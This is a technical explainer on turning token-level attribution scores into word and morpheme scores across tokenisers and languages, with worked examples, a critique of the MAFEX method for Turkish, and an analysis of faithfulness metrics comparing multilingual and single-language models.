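The check is barely possible in some languages. Qwen3 splits Gujarati almost into single characters, so there are only about 13 possible ways to split a typical test sentence, compared with roughly 10⁶⁰ for Gemma 3. Many Armenian sentences can be split in only one way. Qwen3 users can still remove a whole word in these languages and compare the result with the sum of the scores of the word's tokens.

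## Scoring words and word parts instead of tokens

Users can give a word that is split into several tokens a single score in two ways. They can score each token and then combine the scores, or they can hide and show the whole word so that it counts as one feature. Zafar and colleagues, who scored English sentences rather than words, call the first method indirect and the second direct.

### Combining afterwards or starting with words

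Adding up the Shapley values of a word's pieces can give quite a different score from hiding whole words. In the earlier two-word example, adding up the pieces gave the split word 1/3 or 2/3, while hiding whole words gives it 1/2 however the tokeniser splits it. Owen values give the same word totals as hiding whole words, but they require running the model on parts of words.

Scoring words directly also takes fewer model runs. If a sentence's twenty tokens form eight words, computing exact Shapley values takes 2⁸ = 256 runs instead of over a million.

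For longer texts, programs have to sample, and adding up token scores doesn't remove the resulting noise. Zafar and colleagues found that sentence rankings were more stable than token rankings when they hid whole sentences, but often less stable when they added up sampled token scores. If the errors of *k* tokens are independent and equally large, the error of their sum is √*k* times the error of one token.

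With Integrated Gradients, both ways give the same score. Suppose a single dial *z* moves all the pieces of a word together from the baseline (*z* = 0) to the real text (*z* = 1), so that piece *i* has the embedding *b*ᵢ + *z*(*e*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ). The slope of the output with respect to the dial is then a sum over the pieces:

∂*f*/∂*z* = Σ over the pieces *i* of (*e*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · ∂*f*/∂*e*ᵢ

If we average this along the path, moving the dials of all words together, we get the sum of the pieces' Integrated Gradients scores, so the sum is the score the word would get as one feature. The same holds for gradient times input, where the baseline is zero and we take the slope at *z* = 1.

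The sums can still be uninformative. Zafar and colleagues compared two classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and also compared one of them with a copy whose classification layers had random weights. Adding up Integrated Gradients scores by sentence mostly raised the agreement between the two trained classifiers, which is a good sign. Unfortunately, it also raised the agreement with the partly randomized copy. One possible reason is that long sentences collect more scores and so tend to rank high in any model. Words with many pieces could rank high for the same reason.

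Token scores are worth keeping even when word scores are the main result. Hong and colleagues point out that a high score on one token can show what triggers the model's memory of the full word, and the word's total score hides this.

### Four rules for combining token scores

Suppose a tokeniser splits one word into three pieces, whose scores are 0.30, 0.10 and −0.05, and keeps another word whole, which scores 0.25. In the third row of the table, the split word's scores have the opposite signs.

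| Word | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.30, 0.10, −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Unsplit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Split, signs reversed | −0.30, −0.10, 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.12 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. The sum, the maximum and the norm all rank the split word above the unsplit one, while the mean ranks it second. In the third row, a word that counts strongly against the prediction gets a small positive score from the maximum, and its norm doesn't show whether it counts for or against.

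None of the rules is right for every method, because methods divide credit among pieces differently. Suppose a word deserves a score of 0.40 and has four pieces:

| How the method scores the pieces | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pieces share the credit: 0.10 each | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Every piece gets full credit: 0.40 each | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

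Summing the scores of a word's pieces is right when the pieces share the credit, as they do in methods whose scores add up to a fixed total. If every piece gets full credit, as in occlusion when the model needs all of them, the mean and the maximum are right, but real words fall somewhere between these two cases.

Another weakness of the mean is that it falls when the tokeniser splits off a piece that contributes nothing. If the word in the first table had a fourth piece with a score of 0, its mean would fall from 0.12 to 0.09. This pushes inflected words down the ranking in Turkish or Finnish simply because they have more endings.

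The maximum has the opposite weakness when scores are noisy. It tends to be higher for words with more pieces, because each piece is another chance of a high score. If the scores were only normally distributed noise, the highest of three pieces would average 0.85 standard deviations above the score of a single token.

### What published papers do

*Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the SHAP values of each word's tokens, which keeps the total equal to the model's output. This sum can still depend on how the tokeniser splits the word, so the paper goes too far in saying that summing makes the analysis reflect linguistic patterns rather than quirks of the tokeniser. Its method of finding words also doesn't transfer to every language. One of its rules starts a new word wherever a capital follows a lowercase letter, which can't happen in Arabic, Hindi or Thai because their scripts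 have no capitals.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, take the maximum score among a word's tokens for gradient norms, Integrated Gradients norms, occlusion and LIME. They treat all importance scores as positive, so the problem with signs mostly doesn't arise. *Learning to Explain* (2026) also takes the maximum, to compare token scores from BERT with words that people marked, and says this makes the evaluation independent of differences in how words are split. The rule does put every method on the same units, but the maximum still changes with the number of pieces in a word.

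Averaging the scores of word pieces seems to be rarer. Two papers use a mean for something else. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* averages over the coordinates of one word's embedding, a separate step that a later section covers. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) averages embeddings before computing scores, so that several tokens become one feature.

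The second of these papers is also one of the few to compare rules. It scores the worked examples that a prompt gives a model before the real question. Sums and maxima led to the same overall trends, and so did averaging the embeddings, except with gradient times input in one task. This is mildly reassuring, but words are harder because their lengths vary more. The examples in a prompt usually have similar lengths, while one word may have a single token and the next word five.

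For someone choosing a rule, the method matters most:

| Method | Word score | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, LIME | Hide and show whole words. If only token scores exist, add them. | Sums depend on the tokeniser. |
| Occlusion | Delete the whole word. | The rest may be ungrammatical. |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Add the signed scores. | The baseline affects every score. |
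| Gradient norm | Take the Euclidean norm of the pieces' norms. | Words with more pieces tend to score higher. |
| Attention | Add the weights. | Words with more pieces tend to score higher. |

A word's gradient norm is the square root of the sum of its tokens' squared gradient norms, because the word's token embeddings are treated as one long vector. It measures how fast the output can change when all of those embeddings change together. For attention, it helps to print each word's share of the tokens next to its share of the attention weight, since even weight spread equally over tokens favours words with more tokens.

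### Text without spaces between words

All of this assumes that the user knows where words begin and end. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so a separate program, called a word segmenter, has to find the boundaries. These may not match the tokeniser's boundaries.

The Chinese phrase 研究生命起源 ("to research the origin of life") consists of the words 研究 ("research"), 生命 ("life") and 起源 ("origin"). A tokeniser might instead start with the token 研究生, which on its own means "graduate student". Suppose it produces these tokens, with invented scores:

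| Token | 研究生 | 命 | 起源 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The first token covers all of "research" and half of "life", and there is no principled way to divide its 0.20 between them. A safe solution is to cut the text only where a token and a word both end:

1. List the positions where tokens end, counted in characters: 3, 4 and 6.
2. List the positions where words end: 2, 4 and 6.
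3. Keep the positions in both lists: 4 and 6.
4. Add up the scores between them: 0.25 for 研究生命 and 0.10 for 起源.

These scores are coarser than word scores, but each one belongs to a definite stretch of text. To score 生命 ("life") separately from "research", the user can delete it from the text and run the tokeniser again. The change in the output gives the score for 生命, but part of that change may come from the neighbouring characters forming different tokens.

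Segmenters also differ in how they split the same text. One may keep 不满意 ("not satisfied") whole, while another separates the negation 不. Common Japanese tools cut 食べられなかった ("could not eat") into four parts, though a reader may think of it as one verb. If the most important word changes with the segmenter, it is better to report scores for longer phrases or to show the scores from both segmenters.

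Spaces can also mislead. In Vietnamese they separate syllables, so a program that splits at spaces cuts *sinh viên* ("student") in two.

LIME's standard text tool can break up words even in languages that put spaces between them. It splits text at any character that Python's pattern matcher doesn't class as a letter, digit or underscore. Hindi vowel signs aren't classed as letters, so the tool reduces हिन्दी ("Hindi") to the three consonants ह, न and द and scores each as a word. Users can avoid this by supplying their own splitting function.

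### Characters in several tokens

Suppose a byte-level tokeniser splits the Japanese character 食 ("eat") into three tokens, one per byte, and their scores are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.07. No single token corresponds to anything a reader can see, and deleting one leaves bytes that aren't valid text. Some programs print such tokens as unrelated symbols. For example, GPT-2's display alphabet shows the three bytes of 食 as é£Ł.

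The token scores should therefore first be combined into character scores. For Integrated Gradients, this means adding them, which gives 0.12. Methods that delete text should keep or delete the three bytes together. When a token contains the end of one character and the beginning of the next, the two characters have to share a score, as in the Chinese example. Many tokeniser libraries return each token's position in the text, which is more reliable for matching tokens to characters than the printed token.

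### Arabic and Hebrew particles

In Arabic and Hebrew, the text between two spaces often contains several words, because conjunctions, prepositions and articles attach to what follows. Hebrew *veshemehabayit* means "and that from the house". Arabic *walan* joins *wa* ("and") to *lan* ("will not"), so deleting it removes both a conjunction and a negation. A single score for *walan* doesn't show which of the two mattered, although it was probably the negation.

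A segmenter can separate the particles, but it has to guess from context. Without vowel marks, the Hebrew spelling בצל can mean "onion" or "in the shade". Only the second meaning has a boundary after the first letter, so splitting the word when it means "onion" produces a preposition that isn't there. Scoring whole written words avoids such mistakes but shows less detail than scoring the separated particles. It makes sense to score whole words first, then score the parts of only those with high scores.

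### Turkish suffixes

A Turkish word can hold a whole clause, and one suffix in the middle can reverse its meaning. Altinok (2026), in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, lists *gelmeyecekti* ("was not going to come") as *gel* + *me* + *yecek* + *ti*, where *-me-* marks negation. If a classifier labels the word negative, a single score for the whole word can't show whether the label depended on the stem *gel* ("come") or on the negation.

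The most direct test compares the word with its positive form, *gelecekti* ("was going to come"). The difference in output measures the effect of the negation. To make the positive form, the user has to delete *me* and change the following suffix from *-yecek* to *-ecek*. Deleting *me* alone leaves *gelyecekti*, which isn't a Turkish word, so the user needs a program that generates correct forms or a speaker of the language.

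The letters *me* don't always mark negation. *Gelme* can mean "don't come" or "coming", so a program that divides words into morphemes has to take the sentence into account.

Kilic and Tulu (2025) instead call for explanations at the level of phrases, arguing that scores for single words miss interactions shaped by Turkish word structure. But phrases interact in English too, and Turkish's long words with many suffixes seem to be a better argument for scoring smaller units.

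### MAFEX: from tokens to morphemes

Yagiz and Horasan (2026), in *Beyond the Token*, propose a method that scores morphemes. They call it MAFEX and presented it at SIGTURK, a workshop on Turkic languages. It works in four steps:

1. Compute a score for each token with an existing method such as Integrated Gradients.
2. Divide the word into morphemes and record in a matrix *A* which token belongs to which morpheme. Each token belongs to exactly one.
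3. Multiply the matrix by the token scores: φ_morph = *A* φ_tok.
4. Mix the result with an ablation score φ_causal, which measures how the output changes when a morpheme is removed: *S* = λ φ_morph + (1 − λ) φ_causal, with λ = 0.7.

Their example word is *Gelemedim* ("I could not come"), with the tokens *Gel*, *e*, *me* and *dim*. Here *gel* means "come", *eme* "could not", and *dim* combines the past tense with "I". If *dim* counts as one unit for now, the matrix has a row for each unit and a column for each token:

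| | Gel | e | me | dim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| eme | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the four tokens score 0.25, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.10, and that ablation gives the numbers in the third column below:

| Unit | After multiplying by *A* | Ablation score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gel | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.220 |
| eme | 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.416 |
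| dim | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.085 |

The highest-scoring token was *Gel*, but the highest-scoring morpheme is *eme*, as a Turkish reader would expect. Yagiz and Horasan describe the third step as a linear projection, but with a matrix like this, it is just the sum rule applied to morphemes. In the paper's illustration, each token matches one morpheme, so this step changes nothing.

Removing *eme* happens to leave *geldim* ("I came"), so the ablation score for *eme* measures the effect of reversing the meaning, as with *des* in *desagradable*. Mixing the two kinds of score in the fourth step makes sense only if they are on the same scale. The final scores also may not add up to the change in output that Integrated Gradients explains.

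A more basic difficulty is that a token can contain two morphemes. The page for the accompanying *MAFEX* software on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, divides the same word into *gel*, *eme*, *di* and *m*. The token *dim* then covers both the past tense and "I", which breaks the rule that each token belongs to one morpheme. Putting a 1 in both rows would count the token's score of 0.10 twice. Giving each morpheme 0.05 would preserve the total, but nothing in the model's output justifies an equal split. Because the matrix can't separate morphemes that the tokeniser has joined, the user has to score *dim* as one unit or test changed forms of the word.

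### What the MAFEX result measures

Yagiz and Horasan tested MAFEX on 20 Turkish examples with four models. They used F1@1, which compares the highest-scoring item with the key morpheme of each example. MAFEX reached 91.25 per cent on average, while the token-level baselines (Integrated Gradients, SHAP and the related method DeepLIFT) reached 13.75 per cent.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, even with only 20 examples, but it is less clear what the gap means. If the examples were a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval around 91 per cent would run from roughly 71 to 98 per cent.

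Yagiz and Horasan don't say who chose the key morphemes. If someone who designed the method chose them, the examples may be biased in its favour, even unintentionally. At the least, several Turkish speakers should mark the key morphemes independently, without seeing any scores, and the paper should report how often they agree.

The baselines may also have had little chance of scoring well, because they return tokens, and a token can match a key morpheme exactly only if the tokeniser has cut out that morpheme whole. For *Gelemedim*, neither *e* nor *me* matches *eme*, so a baseline could give all the importance to the right part of the word and still be counted as wrong.

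A fairer comparison would count a baseline as correct when its top token lies inside the key morpheme. Adding up Integrated Gradients scores within morphemes, without the ablation score (λ = 1) that the baselines lack, would show how much the grouping achieves by itself.

The published MAFEX formula has no place for extra weight on particular morphemes, such as negating suffixes, and the paper mentions no such weights. The entries of *A* are only 0 or 1, so a negation counts no more than a case ending. Linguistic knowledge does enter the scores through the morpheme boundaries. If the same analysis supplies both the boundaries and the key morphemes, MAFEX's answers will automatically have the right form.

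Most importantly, agreement with a key morpheme tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. A model could recognise complaints by the verb stem and ignore the suffix, and an explanation that highlighted the suffix would still get a perfect score. The result therefore doesn't support Yagiz and Horasan's claim to have set "the new standard for faithful multilingual interpretability". The tests also cover only Turkish.

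The PyPI page does list numbers as removal-test metrics, which would help assess faithfulness. For BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT, they are 0.42 for token-level Integrated Gradients, 0.50 for a random choice and 0.68 for MAFEX. But the page calls them "expected results", and they don't appear in the paper. The page also refers to a benchmark of 850 examples, while the paper used 20. Until someone publishes the measurements, these numbers are best treated as predictions.

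Adding up token scores within each morpheme is still a reasonable idea and takes almost no computation once the boundaries are known, but it needs a better test.

### Attribution maps for Turkish tokenisers

Altinok trained BERT-style Turkish models with vocabularies of 2,000 to 128,000 tokens and coloured the words of a few sentences by their importance scores. The resulting maps each show a single sentence, so they can suggest how vocabulary size affects explanations but can't establish it.

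In one example, the model has to judge whether a sentence containing the malformed word *kullanmabilen* is acceptable. The tokeniser splits the word into *kullan*, *ma*, *bil* and *en* with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, and into *kullanma* and *bilen* with 32,000. Altinok describes the LIME map for the smaller vocabulary as fragmented and the map for the larger one as sharply focused, though the overall caption calls both sharply focused.

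Some of the fading would occur even if the two models treated the word identically. In the simplified LIME calculation from the previous section, if a word matters only when complete, each piece gets a weight of 1/2 when the word is split into two pieces, but only 1/8 when it is split into four. A paler map is therefore not evidence that a model handles the word less well. Scoring whole words would make the comparison fairer.

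The maps for a film review are more encouraging. With each of five tokenisers, they highlight *memnun etmedi* ("did not satisfy") and the complaints that the film is clichéd and slow. Smaller vocabularies spread the colour over more pieces, but the main negative phrases remain visible. This suggests that the important words can stay highlighted when the tokeniser changes, at least in a sentence with such obvious cues.

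A third set of maps, for models that analyse grammar, needs more caution. Altinok computed Integrated Gradients, took the norm of each token's result and added up the norms within each word. Adding up norms can favour words with many pieces, as explained in the previous section. For display, Altinok then spread each word's total evenly over its tokens.

Altinok concludes that the chain of endings on the verb *karalıyordum* ("I was scribbling") remains the main source of evidence. The maps can show that the verb scores highly, but not that its endings do, because they give every piece of the verb the same colour. The verb's total may also be high partly because it has many pieces. Anyone who wants to study suffixes should display the original token scores.

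### Negating prefixes and suffixes in English

English has a simpler version of the Turkish problem in words such as *uninteresting* and *effortless*. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) checked whether tokenisers keep the negating part of 2,089 such words as a separate token. BERT cuts *anticlinal* into *anti*, *clin* and *al*, which preserves the negating part. GPT-4 produces *antic*, *l* and *inal*, which merges it into a longer token, and Llama 2 produces *ant*, *ic*, *l* and *inal*, which splits it. T5's tokeniser performed best, but it preserved the negating part in only about 75 per cent of the words.

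GPT-4's tokenizer puts the prefix *anti* inside the token *antic*, so the prefix has no score of its own. Combining the scores of *antic* and its neighbouring tokens gives a score for the whole word, but not for the prefix. The Turkish token *dim* has the same problem.

The models often classified the words correctly anyway. Truong and colleagues gave them two worked examples and asked whether each word contained a negation. They then repeated the test with a hyphen after the prefix or before the suffix, as in *un-intended*, so that the tokeniser would usually keep the negating part separate. The table covers only words that contain a negation.

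| Model | Negating part preserved | With hyphen | Correct answers | With hyphen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 93% | 89% | 92% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 66% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) | 75% | 97% | 86% | 95% |

The hyphen helped all three models, Llama 2 the most. But it also makes the prefix easier to spot, so the gain may not come from the tokeniser alone. Truong and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between correct splitting and correct answers when the words had no hyphens. A bad split is therefore more likely to make scores harder to read than to make the model misunderstand the word.

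They also computed Integrated Gradients for Flan-T5 and show maps of selected words. When the task was to label a word's sentiment, negating prefixes and suffixes that turned a neutral or positive root negative received high scores. When the task was to detect negation, they saw no clear pattern. They still took a comparison of three words, one for each kind of split, as a sign that the model combines information from several pieces. The accuracy figures make that plausible, but three selected maps add little evidence for it.

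A token's spelling is a poor guide to its meaning in English too. T5's tokeniser splits *unidirectional* into tokens that start with *un*, although the word contains no negation. Flan-T5 answered correctly for 96 per cent of 330 words that begin or end with such a misleading token, and most of its errors were on words beginning with *uni-*. Users should check that a word contains a negation before concluding from a high score on *un* or *me* that the model relied on one.

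## Testing scores by removing text, in multilingual and single-language models

MAFEX's evaluation tested plausibility. Removal tests take out the top-scoring tokens (the rationale) and are meant to measure faithfulness instead. The two usual measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of English datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer.

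### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability when the rationale is missing. Sufficiency is how well the prediction survives when only the rationale is left. Here, p(*X*) is the probability of the predicted class for the full text, p(*X* without *R*) the probability without the rationale, and p(*R*) the probability for the rationale alone:

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(*X*) − p(*X* without *R*))

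sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(*X*) − p(*R*))

In this form, higher is better for both. Some papers report the drop p(*X*) − p(*R*) itself as sufficiency, and then lower is better.

The same drop means more when the text as a whole had little effect on the prediction. Zhao and Aletras therefore divide each drop by the drop for a blank input, in which every embedding is zero. If p(0) is the probability for the blank input and all the differences are positive, their normalised versions are:

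normalised comprehensiveness = (p(*X*) − p(*X* without *R*)) / (p(*X*) − p(0))

normalised sufficiency = 1 − (p(*X*) − p(*R*)) / (p(*X*) − p(0))

Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.90 for the full text, 0.70 without the rationale, 0.80 for the rationale alone and 0.50 for the blank input. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, or 0.20/0.40 = 0.50 after normalising. Sufficiency is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, or 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75 after normalising. Removing the rationale therefore loses half of the 0.40 that the full text adds over the blank input, and the rationale alone keeps three quarters of it.

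Both measures depend on the length of the rationale. Zhao and Aletras average them over rationales of 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens, or 1, 5 and 10 per cent for long texts. They then divide the average by the result for randomly assigned scores. For example, an average of 0.50 and a random result of 0.40 would give 1.25. The results below from their comparison are all such ratios, so 1 means no better than random and higher is better.

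Even normalised values can mislead when compared across models. Suppose one model labels a text negative if it contains *Personne* or *ne*, and another only if it contains both. Removing one of the two words leaves the first model's output unchanged and reduces the second's to the level of a blank input. With a one-word rationale, comprehensiveness is therefore 0 for the first model and 1 for the second, although no other word would have given a higher value for either. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to make this point about averages over rationale lengths. The highest and lowest possible values depend on a model's inner workings, so a difference between two models may reflect these limits rather than the quality of the scores. The paper proposes a version of the measure that corrects for the limits, but it takes a lot of computation. Comparing attribution methods on a single model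 is safer.

### Soft versions

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency ignore the scores within the rationale. If two methods pick the same two tokens but rank them differently, they get the same result. Removing whole tokens also produces texts unlike anything in the training data. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposes soft versions to address both problems, which partly alter every token instead of removing a few completely.

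The soft versions set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero at random. For a token with score *a*, between 0 and 1, each number survives with this probability:

- soft sufficiency: *a*
- soft comprehensiveness: 1 − *a*

If a token has a score of 0.8 and its embedding has 768 numbers, soft sufficiency keeps about 614 of them and soft comprehensiveness about 154. The program runs the model on the damaged embeddings and puts the new probability into the same formulas as before. This method doesn't require choosing a rationale length. The formulas also work for models that write text if the next token replaces the predicted class. *ReAGent* (2024) used them this way on models with up to about 7 billion parameters.

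Zhao and Aletras measured how often each metric rated the scores of a real attribution method above random scores on English texts. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9 per cent of cases and the hard version in 39.4 per cent. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2 and 34.9 per cent. The soft versions did clearly better, but a coin toss would reach 50 per cent. Ties may explain part of the poor result, because the formulas turn every negative drop into zero and a tie counts against the real method. Still, a metric that rates real scores above random ones only about half the time is weak evidence of a method's quality. The two versions of comprehensiveness also rank the methods differently. DeepLIFT came first of five by the soft version and fourth by the hard one.

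*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that soft metrics are also affected by the overall size of the scores. Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and another gives them exactly half as much. The ranking and proportions are the same, but soft comprehensiveness deletes an average of 60 per cent of the embedding values for the first method and 30 per cent for the second. The first will usually look better just because more is deleted. To correct this, the paper transforms the scores so that the expected share of values kept matches a chosen target.

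This also matters when a tokeniser splits words. Attention weights add up to 1, so they average 1/12 if a text is split into 12 tokens and 1/30 if the same text is split into 30. Unless the user rescales the weights, soft sufficiency keeps about 8 per cent of the input with 12 tokens and 3 per cent with 30.

### Twenty per cent of what?

When rationale length is set as a percentage of tokens, its effect on the text depends on the tokeniser. If one tokeniser splits a ten-word sentence into 12 tokens, removing 20 per cent takes out about 2 tokens. If another splits the same sentence into 30 tokens, removing 20 per cent takes out 6. Those 6 tokens may be two complete words of three tokens each, which leaves eight words intact, or one piece from each of six words, which leaves four words intact and six damaged.

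A rationale can be too short to contain a whole word. In a 20-token sentence, a 10 per cent rationale has two tokens, so it can't contain all three pieces of *desagradable* even if the scores are perfect.

Dividing by the result for random scores doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a ten-word sentence contains one decisive word, and perfect scores always lead to its complete removal. The table shows how often removing a random 20 per cent of tokens destroys that word, and by what factor perfect scores beat random ones.

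| Tokens in the sentence | How the model treats a damaged word | Random removal destroys the word | Perfect scores ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (one per word) | – | 20% | 5 |
| 30 (three per word) | Losing any piece destroys it | 50% | 2 |
| 30 (three per word) | Only losing all three destroys it | 0.5% | about 200 |

The scores are perfect in every row, yet the ratio ranges from 2 to about 200. So a low ratio for a model that splits many words may mean only that random deletions do a lot of damage in that model.

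Removing whole words solves most of this. The user ranks the words by word score, deletes the top 20 per cent from the text, and then runs the tokeniser. In the example, this deletes two words for every model, and all the models read the same remaining text. Removing whole words makes models comparable within one language, but less so across languages, because one Turkish word can express as much as an English clause.

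### Five languages and twelve models

Zhao and Aletras measured rationales in tokens in their 2024 comparison, so the unit problem applies to its main results. They studied twelve encoder models, an older type that classifies text rather than writing it. Ten were single-language models, with a BERT and a RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT) for each of English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. The other two were multilingual BERT (mBERT), which learned from Wikipedia in 104 languages, and XLM-R, the multilingual counterpart of RoBERTa.

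Each language had three datasets, with tasks such as sentiment and topic classification, spotting paraphrases, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Zhao and Aletras applied five attribution methods to every model: attention, attention multiplied by its gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The first two gave nearly identical results, so the five are closer to four independent methods.

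The multilingual models were about as accurate as the others. The largest difference was 3.1 percentage points, between Hindi BERT and mBERT. Comprehensiveness, averaged over datasets and methods, differed much more:

| Language | BERT | mBERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.525 | 1.604 | 1.588 | 1.210 |
| Chinese | 1.142 | 1.271 | 1.156 | 1.000 |
| Spanish | 1.046 | 1.214 | 1.176 | 1.055 |
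| French | 1.057 | 1.259 | 1.510 | 1.055 |
| Hindi | 1.177 | 1.157 | 1.097 | 1.084 |

XLM-R scores lower than the single-language RoBERTa models in all five languages, while mBERT scores higher than the single-language BERT models in all but Hindi. Sufficiency points the same way. In French, it is 1.242 for RoBERTa and 1.049 for XLM-R, but 1.047 for BERT and 1.130 for mBERT. So there is no general rule here that multilingual models get less faithful explanations. (The next section covers findings from 2026 that also disagree with this study.)

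The averages hide how much depends on single datasets. These are the French results by task, averaged over the five methods:

| French task | BERT | mBERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1.14 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.03 |
| Inference | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.03 |
| Paraphrases | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.11 |

The sentiment task accounts for about three quarters of the gap between French RoBERTa and XLM-R, and for all of mBERT's advantage over French BERT. On the other two tasks, neither BERT model's rationales do noticeably better than random ones, so there is little point in comparing their faithfulness. The Spanish results for mBERT and BERT show the same pattern. In both languages, the sentiment classifiers were trained on only 2,000 examples, and Zhao and Aletras computed the scores for just the best of three training runs, so another run might have given a rather different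 gap.

The gaps also change with the length of the rationale. Sufficiency is 0.236 higher for mBERT than for Spanish BERT at a rationale length of 10 per cent, but the difference is only 0.027 at 50 per cent.

The single-language models aren't a consistent baseline either. Chinese BERT was trained on 0.4 billion tokens and Spanish RoBERTa on 135 billion. French BERT was trained on Europeana, a collection of digitised historical material, which seems a poor preparation for modern product reviews. mBERT may look good in French partly because French BERT is weak.

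### Why the soft metrics show no gap

With the soft metrics, the differences almost disappear. French soft comprehensiveness is 1.095 for RoBERTa compared with 1.099 for XLM-R, and 1.100 for BERT compared with 1.102 for mBERT. The largest gap in any language, for either soft metric, is 0.051. Zhao and Aletras conclude that multilingual and single-language models don't differ in faithfulness when the test uses all the scores. They suggest that fixed rationale lengths bias the hard metrics and that the soft ones may be less sensitive to tokenisation.

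The detailed results make another explanation more likely, at least for soft comprehensiveness. Zhao and Aletras list 60 French values, for three tasks, four models and five methods, and all lie between 1.07 and 1.11. Hard comprehensiveness ranges from 0.85 to 2.52 on the same combinations. The soft values for English cluster around 1.20, those for Spanish mostly around 1.15, and those for Chinese and Hindi mostly around 1.00. It is hard to see why the language should determine the values so closely when the tasks and models differ so much. A metric that gives nearly the same value to every method and model within a language can't show whether they differ.

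Soft sufficiency varies, but with little pattern. XLM-R scores better than French RoBERTa by 0.111 with scaled attention, but worse by 0.094 with gradient times input. The average difference is close to zero because the differences for individual methods cancel out, which looks more like noise than agreement.

### Larger models

Zhao and Aletras offer two explanations for the opposite results from XLM-R and mBERT. The first is that larger models are more complex and therefore harder to explain. XLM-R has at least 2.2 times as many parameters as the single-language RoBERTa models, while mBERT is closer in size to its single-language counterparts.

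Model size isn't a convincing explanation for the base models, because most of the extra parameters come from a larger vocabulary. XLM-R has 278 million parameters and French RoBERTa has 124 million. Each token in the vocabulary needs an embedding of 768 numbers, which takes 250,000 × 768 = 192 million parameters in XLM-R and 50,000 × 768 = 38 million in French RoBERTa. That leaves 86 million in both, so the layers that process a sentence are equally large. The same calculation gives about 86 million each for mBERT and English BERT. Also, if size were the cause, mBERT should do slightly worse than the BERT models, but it mostly does better.

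XLM-R large is a better test. It has 550 million parameters and twice as many layers as the base model, but the same tokeniser, so a difference between the two can't come from how they split words. The table shows the average gap to the single-language RoBERTa models.

| | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency gap | −0.100 | −0.186 |
| Comprehensiveness gap | −0.226 | −0.197 |

The sufficiency gap grows in all five languages, for instance from −0.143 to −0.300 in English, but the comprehensiveness gap shrinks slightly. Only one of the two measures therefore supports the claim that larger multilingual models have less faithful rationales.

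Depth may well affect these scores. In a comparison of two English BERT models, with 109 and 340 million parameters, the larger one had lower values in 12 of 16 averages. For attention, for example, comprehensiveness fell from 1.699 to 1.564. For Integrated Gradients, however, the larger model had higher values on both measures. Depth also can't explain why XLM-R base differs from models of the same depth.

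### The correlation with fertility

The other explanation is tokenisation. Zhao and Aletras report a correlation of −0.91, in English, Spanish and French, between the gap in fertility (the average number of tokens per word) and the gap in comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness. The more finely a multilingual tokeniser splits words compared with its single-language counterpart, the worse the multilingual model does on this measure.

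The correlation rests on six pairs of models. In the table below, each gap is the multilingual value minus the single-language one.

| Pair | Fertility gap | Comprehensiveness gap used | Gap with XLM-R base |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT and BERT, English | 0.064 | 0.079 | – |
| mBERT and BERT, Spanish | 0.086 | 0.168 | – |
| mBERT and BERT, French | 0.005 | 0.202 | – |
| XLM-R and RoBERTa, English | 0.195 | −0.250 | −0.378 |
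| XLM-R and RoBERTa, Spanish | 0.119 | −0.099 | −0.121 |
| XLM-R and RoBERTa, French | 0.186 | −0.434 | −0.455 |

The published version of this table contains two mistakes. It swaps the labels of the two model families, as a comparison with the appendix shows. It also uses the faithfulness gaps of XLM-R large, although according to the text they come from the tables for the base models. For example, it gives the English sufficiency gap as −0.300, the value for XLM-R large, instead of the base model's −0.143. Using the base values hardly affects the correlations. The correlation for comprehensiveness becomes −0.94, and the one for sufficiency changes from −0.86 to −0.83.

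A more serious problem is that the six pairs form two clusters. The three mBERT pairs have small fertility gaps and positive comprehensiveness gaps, while the three XLM-R pairs have larger fertility gaps and negative comprehensiveness gaps. Any other difference between the two families, such as their training data, would fit these results just as well. If we replace the fertility gap with a 0 for each mBERT pair and a 1 for each XLM-R pair, the correlation with the published comprehensiveness gaps is still −0.89. For sufficiency, it is −0.99, stronger than the correlation with the fertility gap.

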